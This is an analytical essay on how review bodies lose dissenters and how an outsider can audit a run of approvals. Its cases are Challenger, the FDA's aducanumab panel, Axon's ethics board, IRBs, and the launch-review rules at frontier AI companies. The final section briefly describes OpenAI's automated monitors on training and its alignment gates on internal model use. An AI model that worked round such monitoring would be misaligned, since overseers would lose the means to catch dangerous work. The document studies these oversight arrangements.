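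Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody broke this pattern. Managers and engineers were so used to pressure to save money and keep to the schedule that compromise seemed normal. The review process also removed doubts on the way up, so a day of argument over thick packs of charts at the lowest level was reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top. She calls this structural secrecy because information disappeared without anyone trying to hide it.

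Vaughan's evidence on the years before 1986 is stronger than anything in the groupthink studies, because she compared people's statements after the accident with what they had written before it. It is less convincing as a complete account of the final night. Lund said that he had never before had to prove that a booster would fail, which sounds like a break with normal practice. Boisjoly complained that Vaughan had made the participants sound like puppets. The two accounts can be combined. Years of accepted damage may explain why NASA found the objection unconvincing, and pressure from a customer and a boss may explain why Thiokol withdrew it.

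The groupthink account and Vaughan's account predict different effects from losing a dissenter. On the groupthink account, a dissenter makes it harder for others to mistake silence for agreement, so the loss should do immediate harm and an independent successor should repair much of it. On Vaughan's account, the dissenter has usually come to share everyone else's idea of an acceptable risk, so the loss would make less difference, and a successor from the same organisation would soon do the same. Vaughan argued that dismissing or moving people would not prevent another accident, because newcomers in the same posts would face the same forces.

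Later events at NASA mostly support Vaughan. The agency changed its procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team, and by 2003 many of the people had changed too. But that year foam damaged Columbia's wing, after NASA had seen and accepted foam strikes for years. During the flight, managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. Michigan Public reports that the investigators, whom Vaughan assisted, blamed barriers that had "stifled professional differences of opinion". So the culture had normalised a danger again, but people with doubts were also still struggling to be heard.

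A judge can tell which problem a body has from the departed dissenter's earlier votes. If the dissenter approved a series of small exceptions and objected only to the last, a new member will probably inherit the exceptions too, and the body needs to re-examine them. If the dissenter opposed them from the start, finding an equally independent successor is more urgent.

### The FDA's Alzheimer's panel

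The outside experts on an FDA panel have much less to fear than the Thiokol engineers, who were employees with careers to lose, but they can still conclude that objecting is futile. In November 2020 the agency consulted its advisory committee on nervous system drugs about aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. One of the two main trials had failed, and Biogen relied on a later reanalysis of the data to argue that the other showed a benefit.

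Ten of the eleven members of the FDA advisory committee voted against the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab and the other voted "uncertain", according to WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer's drug approval*. Three experts from the meeting repeated the objection in a medical journal the following March, and other members told Alzforum that they agreed, according to its article *Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab*.

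The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It used a procedure called accelerated approval because aducanumab reduced deposits of a protein called amyloid in the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. At the November meeting, the agency had told the committee that it was not relying on amyloid in this way, so the members had not been asked to vote on the argument the agency later used to approve the drug.

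Three committee members resigned within days of the FDA's approval of Aduhelm. They made up a third of the permanent voting members, according to Fierce Biotech's *Harvard's Kesselheim quits AdComm over FDA's Aduhelm approval*. One of them, the neurologist David Knopman, who had been unable to take part in the November meeting, wrote that the approval appeared to have been "foreordained", as Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo neurologist among 2 FDA panel members who resigned* reports. Another, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, wrote that the agency was incapable of using the committee's scientific advice properly, according to McKnight's Senior Living. The FDA replied that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks.

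Nobody had punished these members, and the agency was entitled to overrule them. An advisory body can therefore lose its dissenters even when the override is open and lawful, particularly if they think the decision-maker had decided beforehand. An agency that wants to keep them needs to explain why it disagreed and consult them again if its reasons change.

The resignations did not reverse the approval. In July 2021 the FDA narrowed the recommended use to patients in the early stages of the disease, and its acting head asked for an independent investigation of the agency's contacts with Biogen. A larger setback came in April 2022, when Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024. The resignations added to the publicity, but the weak evidence and the price were already controversial,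 so it's hard to say how much the resignations contributed to these outcomes.

The committee carried on and was still willing to vote against a drug. In March 2022 it voted 6 to 4 that the evidence for AMX0035, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, did not show that the drug worked. Unusually, the FDA called a second meeting that September. The committee then voted 7 to 2 in favour, after further analyses and a promise from the manufacturer to withdraw the drug if a larger trial failed. The FDA approved it, the trial failed in 2024, and the company withdrew the drug.

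Three more votes against would still have left a 7 to 5 majority in favor, though a persuasive objector might have changed other members' minds. In 2023 and 2024 the committee unanimously supported two newer Alzheimer's drugs, lecanemab and donanemab. Both had clearer trial results than aducanumab, so the unanimity isn't evidence that members had become less willing to object.

### Axon's ethics board

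Members of another advisory body resigned while the project they opposed could still be stopped. Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun gun, had an ethics board of 12 outside experts on policing, technology and privacy. In spring 2022 the company asked them about a small trial of drones carrying Tasers, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). It also began to set out the controls it would want if the company went ahead anyway.

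On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, guided by networks of cameras. The board's chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Smith said he was pressing ahead, MPR News reported (*Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022).

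Nine members announced their resignations on June 6. Only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine had apparently been willing to let it proceed. Some members evidently objected more to the new plan, or to being bypassed, than to any use of an armed drone. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. Like the FDA's experts, they could accept being overruled, but not a process that made their advice irrelevant.

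Axon said the same day that it was halting the project (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, Associated Press). The timing suggests that the resignations mattered, since Smith had defended the plan only days earlier. He was also under pressure from wide public criticism of the plan's announcement. Axon gave up fairly little by halting, because it had announced an idea and not a finished product.

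Axon set up a new advisory council and kept pursuing drones. In 2023 it bought a manufacturer of military drones, The Markup reported. The members who resigned had counted Axon's decision to keep facial recognition out of its products among their successes. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list. The old board might not have prevented this either, but Axon was free to change its policy, and most of the people who had argued for it had left.

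### When resigning stops a project

In all three cases, the objectors gained influence by reaching someone outside the organisation. The cases differed in whether the objectors did so in time and whether the outsiders could act.

| Case | When the objection reached the public | Who outside could act | What happened to the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Weeks after the launch | Congress, through Thiokol's NASA contracts | The launch went ahead, and Thiokol later redesigned the joints |
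| Aducanumab | At a public meeting seven months before approval; the resignations came days after it | Medicare, by refusing to pay | The FDA approved the drug, and Biogen dropped it in 2024 |
| Axon's drones | Four days after the announcement, before any product existed | Police customers, investors and the public | Axon halted it the same day |

The committee had voted on aducanumab in public, but publicity alone did not block the drug because the FDA still had the legal power to approve it. By the time the three members resigned, reversing the approval would have meant withdrawing a drug that patients were asking for. Three-quarters of Axon's board resigned together before the company had built anything, which made their objection harder to dismiss as one person's grievance. Axon also sells to police forces and cities, whose officials answer to voters.

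These cases are famous, and the comparison omits resignations that nobody noticed. They still suggest three questions to ask when members of a review body resign over a launch: can the organisation still afford to stop it, are the members free to say publicly why they left, and can a customer, insurer, regulator or legislature act on what they say? If the answer to any of these is no, the resignations will probably do little more than remove the objectors.

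Reviewers who resign lose their early view of a company's plans, even when the resignation achieves its aim. The Policing Project statement describes how membership had let the board see what Axon was thinking of making and warn the public and lawmakers about it. The members who resigned, choosing what Hirschman calls exit over voice, would probably learn of the next project only when the company announced it.

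## How to read a record of approvals: hospital and research ethics committees

Few review bodies lose members as publicly as Axon's ethics board did. An outsider usually has much less to go on, perhaps only a list of past decisions, nearly all of them approvals. Ethics committees in hospitals and universities have produced such lists for decades. Researchers have surveyed these committees and sat in on their meetings, and government investigators once sent three research boards a fake study. A count of refusals is close to useless on its own, but an outsider can learn a good deal from the changes a body demanded and the proposals people withdrew.

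### Advice about patients and permission for research

American hospitals have two kinds of ethics body that are easy to confuse. A hospital ethics committee mostly advises on the care of particular patients, for instance when a family and a doctor disagree about whether to keep treating someone who is dying. The other kind is the research ethics committee, or institutional review board (IRB).

The hospital ethics committee usually only advises, while the institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research, has a veto. Before approving a study, the IRB must find that the study minimises the risks to subjects and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits. Gregory Kutz, who ran special investigations at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, explains this requirement in *Human Subjects Research* (2009). The board also checks the arrangements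 for consent and privacy.

A record without refusals therefore matters more for an IRB than for a hospital committee, which rarely has anything to refuse. The equivalent test for a hospital committee is whether doctors follow its advice when they don't like it.

### Whether doctors follow a hospital committee's advice

In 1983 about 1% of American hospitals had an ethics committee, according to *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States* (2016). By the late 2010s an estimated 86% had an ethics consultation service, which may be a committee, a small team or one consultant. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) reports that estimate from a sample of 600 general hospitals, 77% of which took part, and compares the answers with those from a similar survey Fox published in 2007.

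Most of these services handle few cases. The median service had handled three in the past year, the same number as in the earlier survey, and 14% had handled none. On average, the full committee handled only 22% of a hospital's cases, and small teams or individual consultants handled the rest. Physicians made up 24% of the people who did this work and nurses 23%, followed by social workers, chaplains and administrators at around a tenth each. Lay people made up 4%. Only 8% of everyone doing the work had completed a fellowship or degree in bioethics.

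*Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses the same survey to report whom these people answer to. The senior leader who oversees ethics is the chief executive in 28% of hospitals, the chief medical officer in 24% and the chief nursing officer in 19%. In about 71% of hospitals, nobody is paid specifically for ethics work. Most members presumably depend for pay and promotion on another job in the same hospital, often alongside the doctors whose decisions they discuss.

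Nobody seems to know how often doctors follow the advice they get from ethics consultations. Fox and colleagues compared the two surveys on 46 items, none of which covers this. Only 19% of hospitals formally evaluated their consultation service, down from 28% in the earlier survey. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 48 studies of what consultations achieve and found that the studies measured very different outcomes, few of them with validated tools.

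How much weight clinicians give ethics recommendations may vary. One respondent told Danis and colleagues that it would help if physicians took the committee's recommendations seriously when these went against their own inclinations. Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?* reports that Will Schupmann, a sociologist, interviewed 31 clinical ethicists and found that some ethics services have far more authority than others.

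Even a high rate of compliance would be hard to interpret. The average service recommended a single best course of action in 46% of cases and a range of acceptable courses in 50%. A doctor given a range can comply and still do what he or she had already planned. The rate would be informative only for cases in which the committee recommended one course and the doctor had wanted another.

In *Behind closed doors*, a 1987 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, the physician Bernard Lo warned that hospital ethics committees could fall into groupthink. He pointed out that members may feel pressure to agree, and that their agreement does not make a recommendation right. Nobody appears to have tested his warning. PRIMR, a professional association for people who work in research ethics, has raised the same worry about meetings where someone asks whether everyone agrees, pauses briefly and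 moves on, but it offers no data.

This would be difficult to test because a committee with three cases a year produces very little to analyse, and people may never agree on what the right advice was. Lo's warning also applies less directly now that small teams and individuals handle most cases. A consultant working alone can't suffer from groupthink, but also has no colleague to raise objections.

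### Research boards change far more than they refuse

An older American study, summarised in *Protecting Participants and Facilitating Social and Behavioral Sciences Research*, recorded what an IRB did with new research proposals.

| Decision | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Approved without comment | 27.9% |
| Approved with comments | 64.4% |
| Deferred | 7.7% |
| Refused | None |

The board deferred 13 proposals, 7.7% of those it saw, which implies a total of about 170. Researchers revised nine and won approval for them, and dropped the other four, about 2% of the total. A deferral counts as a block, so the board blocked at least 7.7% of proposals, even though a count of refusals would show none.

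The board deferred proposals for serious reasons. Some studies had such a weak design that the board couldn't weigh the risks against the benefits, some had major faults in the consent form, and some left lay members doubting that the subjects had enough protection. The comments on approved proposals are harder to assess, since a comment might ask for a lower dose or correct a spelling mistake.

The board was unanimous in 97% of its 170 votes, so only about five were split. Since there were 13 deferrals, most of them must have been unanimous. Unanimity is a warning sign that a board has lost its dissenters only if the members always agree to approve.

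These figures are old and come from a small sample, and later research has mostly looked at other things. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covered 198 papers on research ethics review. Of these, 74% examined administrative processes and only 4% studied research participants. In a webinar summarised by HHS, the US health department, Holly Taylor called measuring the effectiveness of IRBs a longstanding challenge.

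We know least about the commercial boards that review studies for a fee. One of them handled close to 90% of the drugs the FDA approved, according to 2015 data that the psychiatrist Robert Klitzman cites in Relias Media's *More Research Needed Into How IRBs Operate and Make Decisions*. He adds that none of the large for-profit boards agreed to take part in research on how they decide.

### Who speaks before the vote

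At the academic boards researchers have been able to observe, a few people do most of the talking. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *The Silent Majority*, studied meetings at eight of the 25 academic medical centres with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. Chairs and primary reviewers, who study an application closely beforehand, contributed a great deal, while the other members contributed little. They concluded that smaller boards might do the job just as well.

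That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which covers how much people talked but not how good their decisions were. A quiet member can still vote no, or give a colleague the courage to object, as Asch's partners did in the line experiments. The finding does suggest that the departures that matter most are those of dissenters who regularly serve as primary reviewers, because they have far more influence than dissenters who only attend. A chair could also take away most of a critic's influence without changing the membership list, by assigning the risky files to somebody else. An auditor should check who reviewed each file as well as who attended the meeting.

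Charles Lidz and his colleagues also recorded 20 meetings in which boards considered 104 applications, according to Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*. Consent came up in 98% of the discussions, but members often skipped other questions that federal rules require them to settle. They did not discuss safety monitoring 73% of the time, or how to minimise risk 37% of the time. Reviewers may have dealt with some of these points before the meeting. Still, it's easy to check a body's minutes for the required questions. There is a problem if members always discuss the wording of a warning but never discuss the danger.

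Laura Stark sat in on full board meetings for her book, which is also called *Behind Closed Doors*. In PRIMR's *The Curious Case of IRB Voting*, she describes how members decided who had the best grounds for speaking and then came to agree with that person. Of the three kinds of grounds she identified, professional experience tended to be the most persuasive.

If safety committees work the same way, a lay member with a correct objection starts at a disadvantage. A committee that lost a dissenter with long experience in the field would lose more than a vote, because a successor without that standing might object just as often and persuade nobody. Stark's book also describes boards using their own earlier decisions as precedents. This makes them consistent, but it could also lead them to repeat an early mistake, much as NASA kept accepting O-ring damage because it had accepted it before.

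Rank can also affect whether members object. In Klitzman's interviews for *From anonymity to "open doors"*, a board described a scientist, new to its meetings, who was appalled by a colleague's proposal but unwilling to raise the problems with him outside the meeting. *Members of the Same Club* describes a junior doctor on another board who criticised studies from his own department. The board told him he could recuse himself because his department might not like him "rattling cages", but he chose to carry on. The offer was presumably kind, but a member who accepts such an offer removes an objection from the vote, and the minutes may then show a unanimous approval.

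### The fake study

Investigators rarely know for certain that a body ought to have refused something. GAO avoided this problem by inventing a study that no board should have approved. Between January 2008 and March 2009, its staff made up a medical device company, a device to help women heal after surgery, and a researcher with a forged medical licence. The device matched several of the FDA's own examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The staff sent the proposal to three real commercial boards, chosen partly because they asked for less paperwork at the start.

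| Board | What it asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A consent form in simpler language | Unanimous approval; the minutes called the device "probably very safe" |
| 2 | Results of the animal tests that the proposal mentioned | GAO withdrew the study; an employee later called it "junk" |
| 3 | A diagram for recording incisions, and details of timing and locations | GAO withdrew the study; a member said the board had voted unanimously to reject it |

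Board 1 believed a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device, although a quick search of the FDA's public database would have found no clearance. The board never saw the animal results. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

ProPublica identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Coast responded that it had been mistaken to think its members' professional credentials protected the system well. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast announced in April 2009 that it would close.

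Coast's file would have looked sound to an auditor with a checklist, because it contained a review by the full board, a demand for changes, a revised form and a vote. Board 2's file would have contained a withdrawn application and no refusal. Coast asked for better wording, while the other two boards asked for information about the procedure and its safety. An auditor who counts demands for changes should therefore count demands for evidence or a safer product separately.

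The test can't show how common such failures are. Even if GAO had picked the three boards at random, one failure in three would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The sponsor was also a fraud, whereas review bodies mostly deal with people who are honest but hopeful. A company's engineers are unlikely to forge a test result, though they may leave out a bad one. Asking to see the underlying data helps against both.

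GAO also set up a fake board, registered it with HHS and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a proposal to add a clinic to a trial involving surgery, and five more companies enquired. Sponsors who can choose their reviewers may look for lenient ones, so if a strict board refuses a study, the sponsor may just take it to another board.

HHS approved the fake company's paperwork as well, and representatives of one of the boards that rejected the study said this had given the company credibility. Lewis (1982), in *The drawbacks of research ethics committees*, had described a similar danger, that a committee's approval takes on a value of its own and investigators who have it feel relieved of some responsibility. A weak review body may therefore be worse than none if engineers take less care because they expect the reviewers to catch mistakes.

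### Four reasons for a record without refusals

Reviewers may never refuse a proposal because they have been captured, meaning that they have come to serve the people whose work they review. There are also innocent explanations. Sponsors may hold back proposals that they expect the body to reject, as in the veto bargaining that Cameron and McCarty describe. Staff and reviewers may fix problems before the vote, or the proposals may have been safe to begin with. Each explanation should leave different traces outside the voting record.

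| Explanation | What an auditor would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Capture | Approved versions barely differ from first drafts; most demands concern wording; members let claims pass without asking for the data |
| Deterrence | Teams abandoned or redesigned plans, and their notes from the time mention the expected objection |
| Problems fixed before the vote | Successive drafts and staff comments show safety changes, with dates before the meeting |
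| Safe proposals | Independent experts who read the same files would also have approved them, and few harms followed |

The most useful documents are usually the first drafts. If the approved version has an extra test, a lower limit or a narrower group of users than the draft, someone made the sponsor change it, and the correspondence should show who. The auditor should then check whether that person is still on the committee.

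The next records to check are those of withdrawn proposals, including the reasons people gave at the time. An organisation may store these separately from its approvals, and a drug or AI model that a company withholds early may never appear on the review body's list. Explanations that managers give years later are weaker evidence, because anyone can claim to have dropped a bad idea out of respect for the reviewers.

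Of the explanations for a record with no refusals, deterrence is the hardest to check and the most likely to hide the loss of a dissenter. Sponsors who spent years preparing for one person's questions may keep preparing for a while after that person leaves, so the record stays the same at first. When they realise that nobody asks those questions any more, their first drafts may get riskier while refusals stay at zero. An auditor could look for this by comparing first drafts from the year before the departure with those from the year after.

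If the documents are missing or ambiguous, an organisation can copy GAO's method. It can take an old, seriously flawed case that the members haven't seen, submit it to its review body as a current proposal, and see whether anyone finds the flaw. One such test proves little, but the organisation knows the right decision in advance, which it doesn't for the proposals on its list of approvals.

### How much a run of approvals can prove

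Suppose a body has reviewed *n* proposals and refused none. If it refuses each proposal with probability *p*, the chance of no refusals at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. A refusal rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Reviews without a refusal | Upper bound on the refusal rate |
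|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Twelve approvals in a row are thus compatible with a body that refuses a fifth of the proposals it reviews. For a long run of *n* approvals with no refusals, the upper bound on the refusal rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*. For the 170 or so proposals in the older IRB study, it is just under 2%.

The calculation assumes that the list is complete, with no refusals or withdrawals under pressure left out, and that the decisions are independent. If the 50 reviews were of small updates to one product, and members approved each because they had approved the last, the record may contain little more information than a handful of independent decisions.

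The bound also assumes that the refusal rate stayed the same, which is doubtful when the membership has changed. If a body approved 50 launches but its dissenter left after the 38th, only the last 12 are evidence about the present members, and the upper bound on their refusal rate rises from 6% to 22%.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the bound applies to how often the body refuses launches of any kind, while someone judging the body wants to know how often it would refuse an unsafe one. Suppose later evidence shows that only two of the 50 launches were unsafe. Then *n* is two, and the upper bound is 78%. A body that stops three unsafe launches in four could have such a record by chance. If none of the 50 was unsafe, the record contains no direct evidence of how often the body would refuse an unsafe launch.

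A tally of approvals would be slow to reveal that a body had lost its dissenter. The invented seven-member body from the discussion of dissenters blocked an unsafe launch about 33% of the time with its dissenter and about 15% of the time with an ordinary successor. It would let three unsafe launches through in a row about 30% of the time with the dissenter and 61% without, so a run of three is only weak evidence that anything has changed. Eight unsafe launches would have to go ahead in a row before the run had less than a 5% chance of happening with the dissenter still on the body.

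## Who can stop a launch at the frontier AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models release only a few major ones a year, so an unbroken run of approvals is weak evidence about their reviewers. The companies' published procedures are a better place to start. Most have a document, often called a frontier safety framework, that sets out the tests a new model must go through. Some also name the people who review the results and decide whether to release the model.

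At OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, executives make the final launch decision, with advice from their staff. Anthropic's policy has required the approval of two executives, while Google's framework requires an internal body to accept the evidence first. The companies revised these rules repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, so the date of each document matters.

### From test result to launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's main rules for launches are in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025). The framework covers three abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself.

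OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with High cyber ability also needs them before large-scale use inside the company. A Critical model needs them during development.

A decision goes through six steps:

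1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk.
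4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group therefore only advises. It can't block a launch by withholding a recommendation either, because under the framework leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

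Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. Chinese company directors who could still get another term were less likely to dissent, and this group's members come up for reappointment every year. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a majority of members might not decide its recommendation. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

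The group does have one less obvious power, which is to decide whether the framework covers a model when that is in doubt. A company can avoid a strict review by classifying a model as too ordinary to need one, so an auditor should ask who decides this and see the list of exempted models.

The framework doesn't name the group's members. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had led the group for two months. Her term may have ended since then. Outsiders can't tell when a review body loses a dissenter if they don't know who its members are.

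OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, along with its decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. But the framework has no rule for recording how individual members voted or why any disagreed. By contrast, the flight certificate for the 2006 shuttle flight recorded the dissent of the two NASA officials who voted against flying.

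Another clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Even with these limits, an objection that would have succeeded one month could fail the next because a competitor has released such a model.

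On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and Europe. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI may not release the model without further safeguards. The company must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what might undermine that judgment. An auditor could later check whether any of those things had happened and whether anyone had reopened the decision.

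The new document doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group a veto. It refers readers to the older framework for who decides, and OpenAI (2026) says that framework is still the foundation of its approach. For European purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees these risks.

### The committee that can overrule OpenAI's executives

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several employees. By September, Altman had left and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, had become chair, according to Obsolete.

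The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The announcement praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. A potential dissenter should have that kind of record, though it doesn't show how he will vote. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he takes no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

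The *Preparedness Framework* lets the committee see OpenAI's processes, review decisions and demand reports, but leaves reversing a decision to the full board. The committee gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under commitments OpenAI made then, the committee can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own standards would allow the release.

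The committee therefore has a veto, and most of its members are outsiders. The weak point is timing, because the framework doesn't require the committee's approval before a release. The chief executive's decision stands unless the committee steps in. The officials in charge of the Challenger launch could also have stopped it, but nobody told them about the engineers' objection. A director should therefore ask whether the committee hears about disagreements within the Safety Advisory Group before a launch.

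### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its strictest rules for the first time. OpenAI announced on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Version 2 of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was still rewriting it.

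OpenAI paused some training and held back its largest planned run while it wrote and applied new requirements. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Neither that post nor OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which explained the slowdown, mentions the Safety Advisory Group or names the person who decided. OpenAI was willing to slow down in this case, but it is unclear whether its reviewers could have forced it to.

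OpenAI also introduced new controls at earlier stages. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block internal use of a model, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff get access. Automated monitors now watch training and testing that involve tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

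This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas before the Challenger launch it fell on those who wanted to wait. But the new rule applies to work inside the company, and the chief executive still decides on releases under the older framework.

OpenAI may extend the same principle. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI was still working on the framework to make this a rule.

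### Anthropic's two signatures and its trust

Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. Version 2.2, however, allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without similar protections. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separated what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and introduced regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would achieve little if less careful developers carried on.

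That argument may be right, but the change weakens the position of an internal objector, who can no longer point to a promise to stop and can only ask for a different conclusion in a report.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, staff reported on a model's abilities and, where necessary, its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether to proceed. Before acting on a decision to go ahead, they had to send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the reports and any internal or external feedback. Anthropic revises the policy often, so anyone assessing the process should check which of these steps the latest version keeps.

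Because both executives had to approve, the Responsible Scaling Officer nearly had a veto. The requirement to pass on internal feedback also meant that a dissenter's written objection could reach others after both executives had rejected it. But in October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who shares responsibility for the research that produces the models. He may understand the risks better than an outsider would, but he also has more reason to want the models to succeed. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to members of the board.

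The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect a growing share of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority, but it doesn't vote on launches, so its influence on any one launch is indirect. Trustees serve one-year terms, as members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group do, but they choose their own successors. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

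### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework on September 22, 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; post updated April 2026). If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, an internal governance body must accept its safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

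On paper, Google's safety framework gives its reviewers a veto over a launch. The framework's previous version, from February 2025, named three bodies that might review the company's response to a dangerous capability: Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Senior company figures lead the first two. The framework doesn't say how members vote, who may remove them, or whether the chief executive can overrule them. A veto may be weaker than it appears when the executives who hold it answer to the same chief executive.

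The other three companies published less about independent review in their 2025 frameworks:

- Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, left the decision to senior leaders after a review by staff from several disciplines. Meta followed it with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026, so the earlier procedure may no longer apply.
- Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive an assessment with a recommendation and make the final decision.
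- The Risk Management Framework that xAI published in August 2025 gave named risks to individual "risk owners" but described no committee that reviews launches.

These companies may have reviewers they don't describe in public, so a framework that mentions no committee doesn't prove that nobody inside can object. Only insiders, such as employees and directors, can ask to see the internal rules.

### The formal powers compared

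The table uses the documents described above. For the Responsible Scaling Officer, it uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. "Unstated" means that the answer is not in those documents.

| Review body or officer | Advisory or veto | Appointed by | Reports to | Removable by | Outside members | Publication of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advisory | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate, at least by not reappointing | None | No rule |
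| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Veto | Foundation board | Foundation board | Unstated | Yes, including the chair | No rule |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Joint approval with the chief executive | Unstated | Board, on serious breaches of the policy | Unstated | None; one employee | No rule |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Neither; elects directors | Existing trustees | No executive | Unstated; shareholders can change its powers | All | No rule |
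| Google's internal councils | Veto at critical capability levels | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | No rule |
| Meta, Microsoft and xAI | No separate review body described | – | – | – | – | – |

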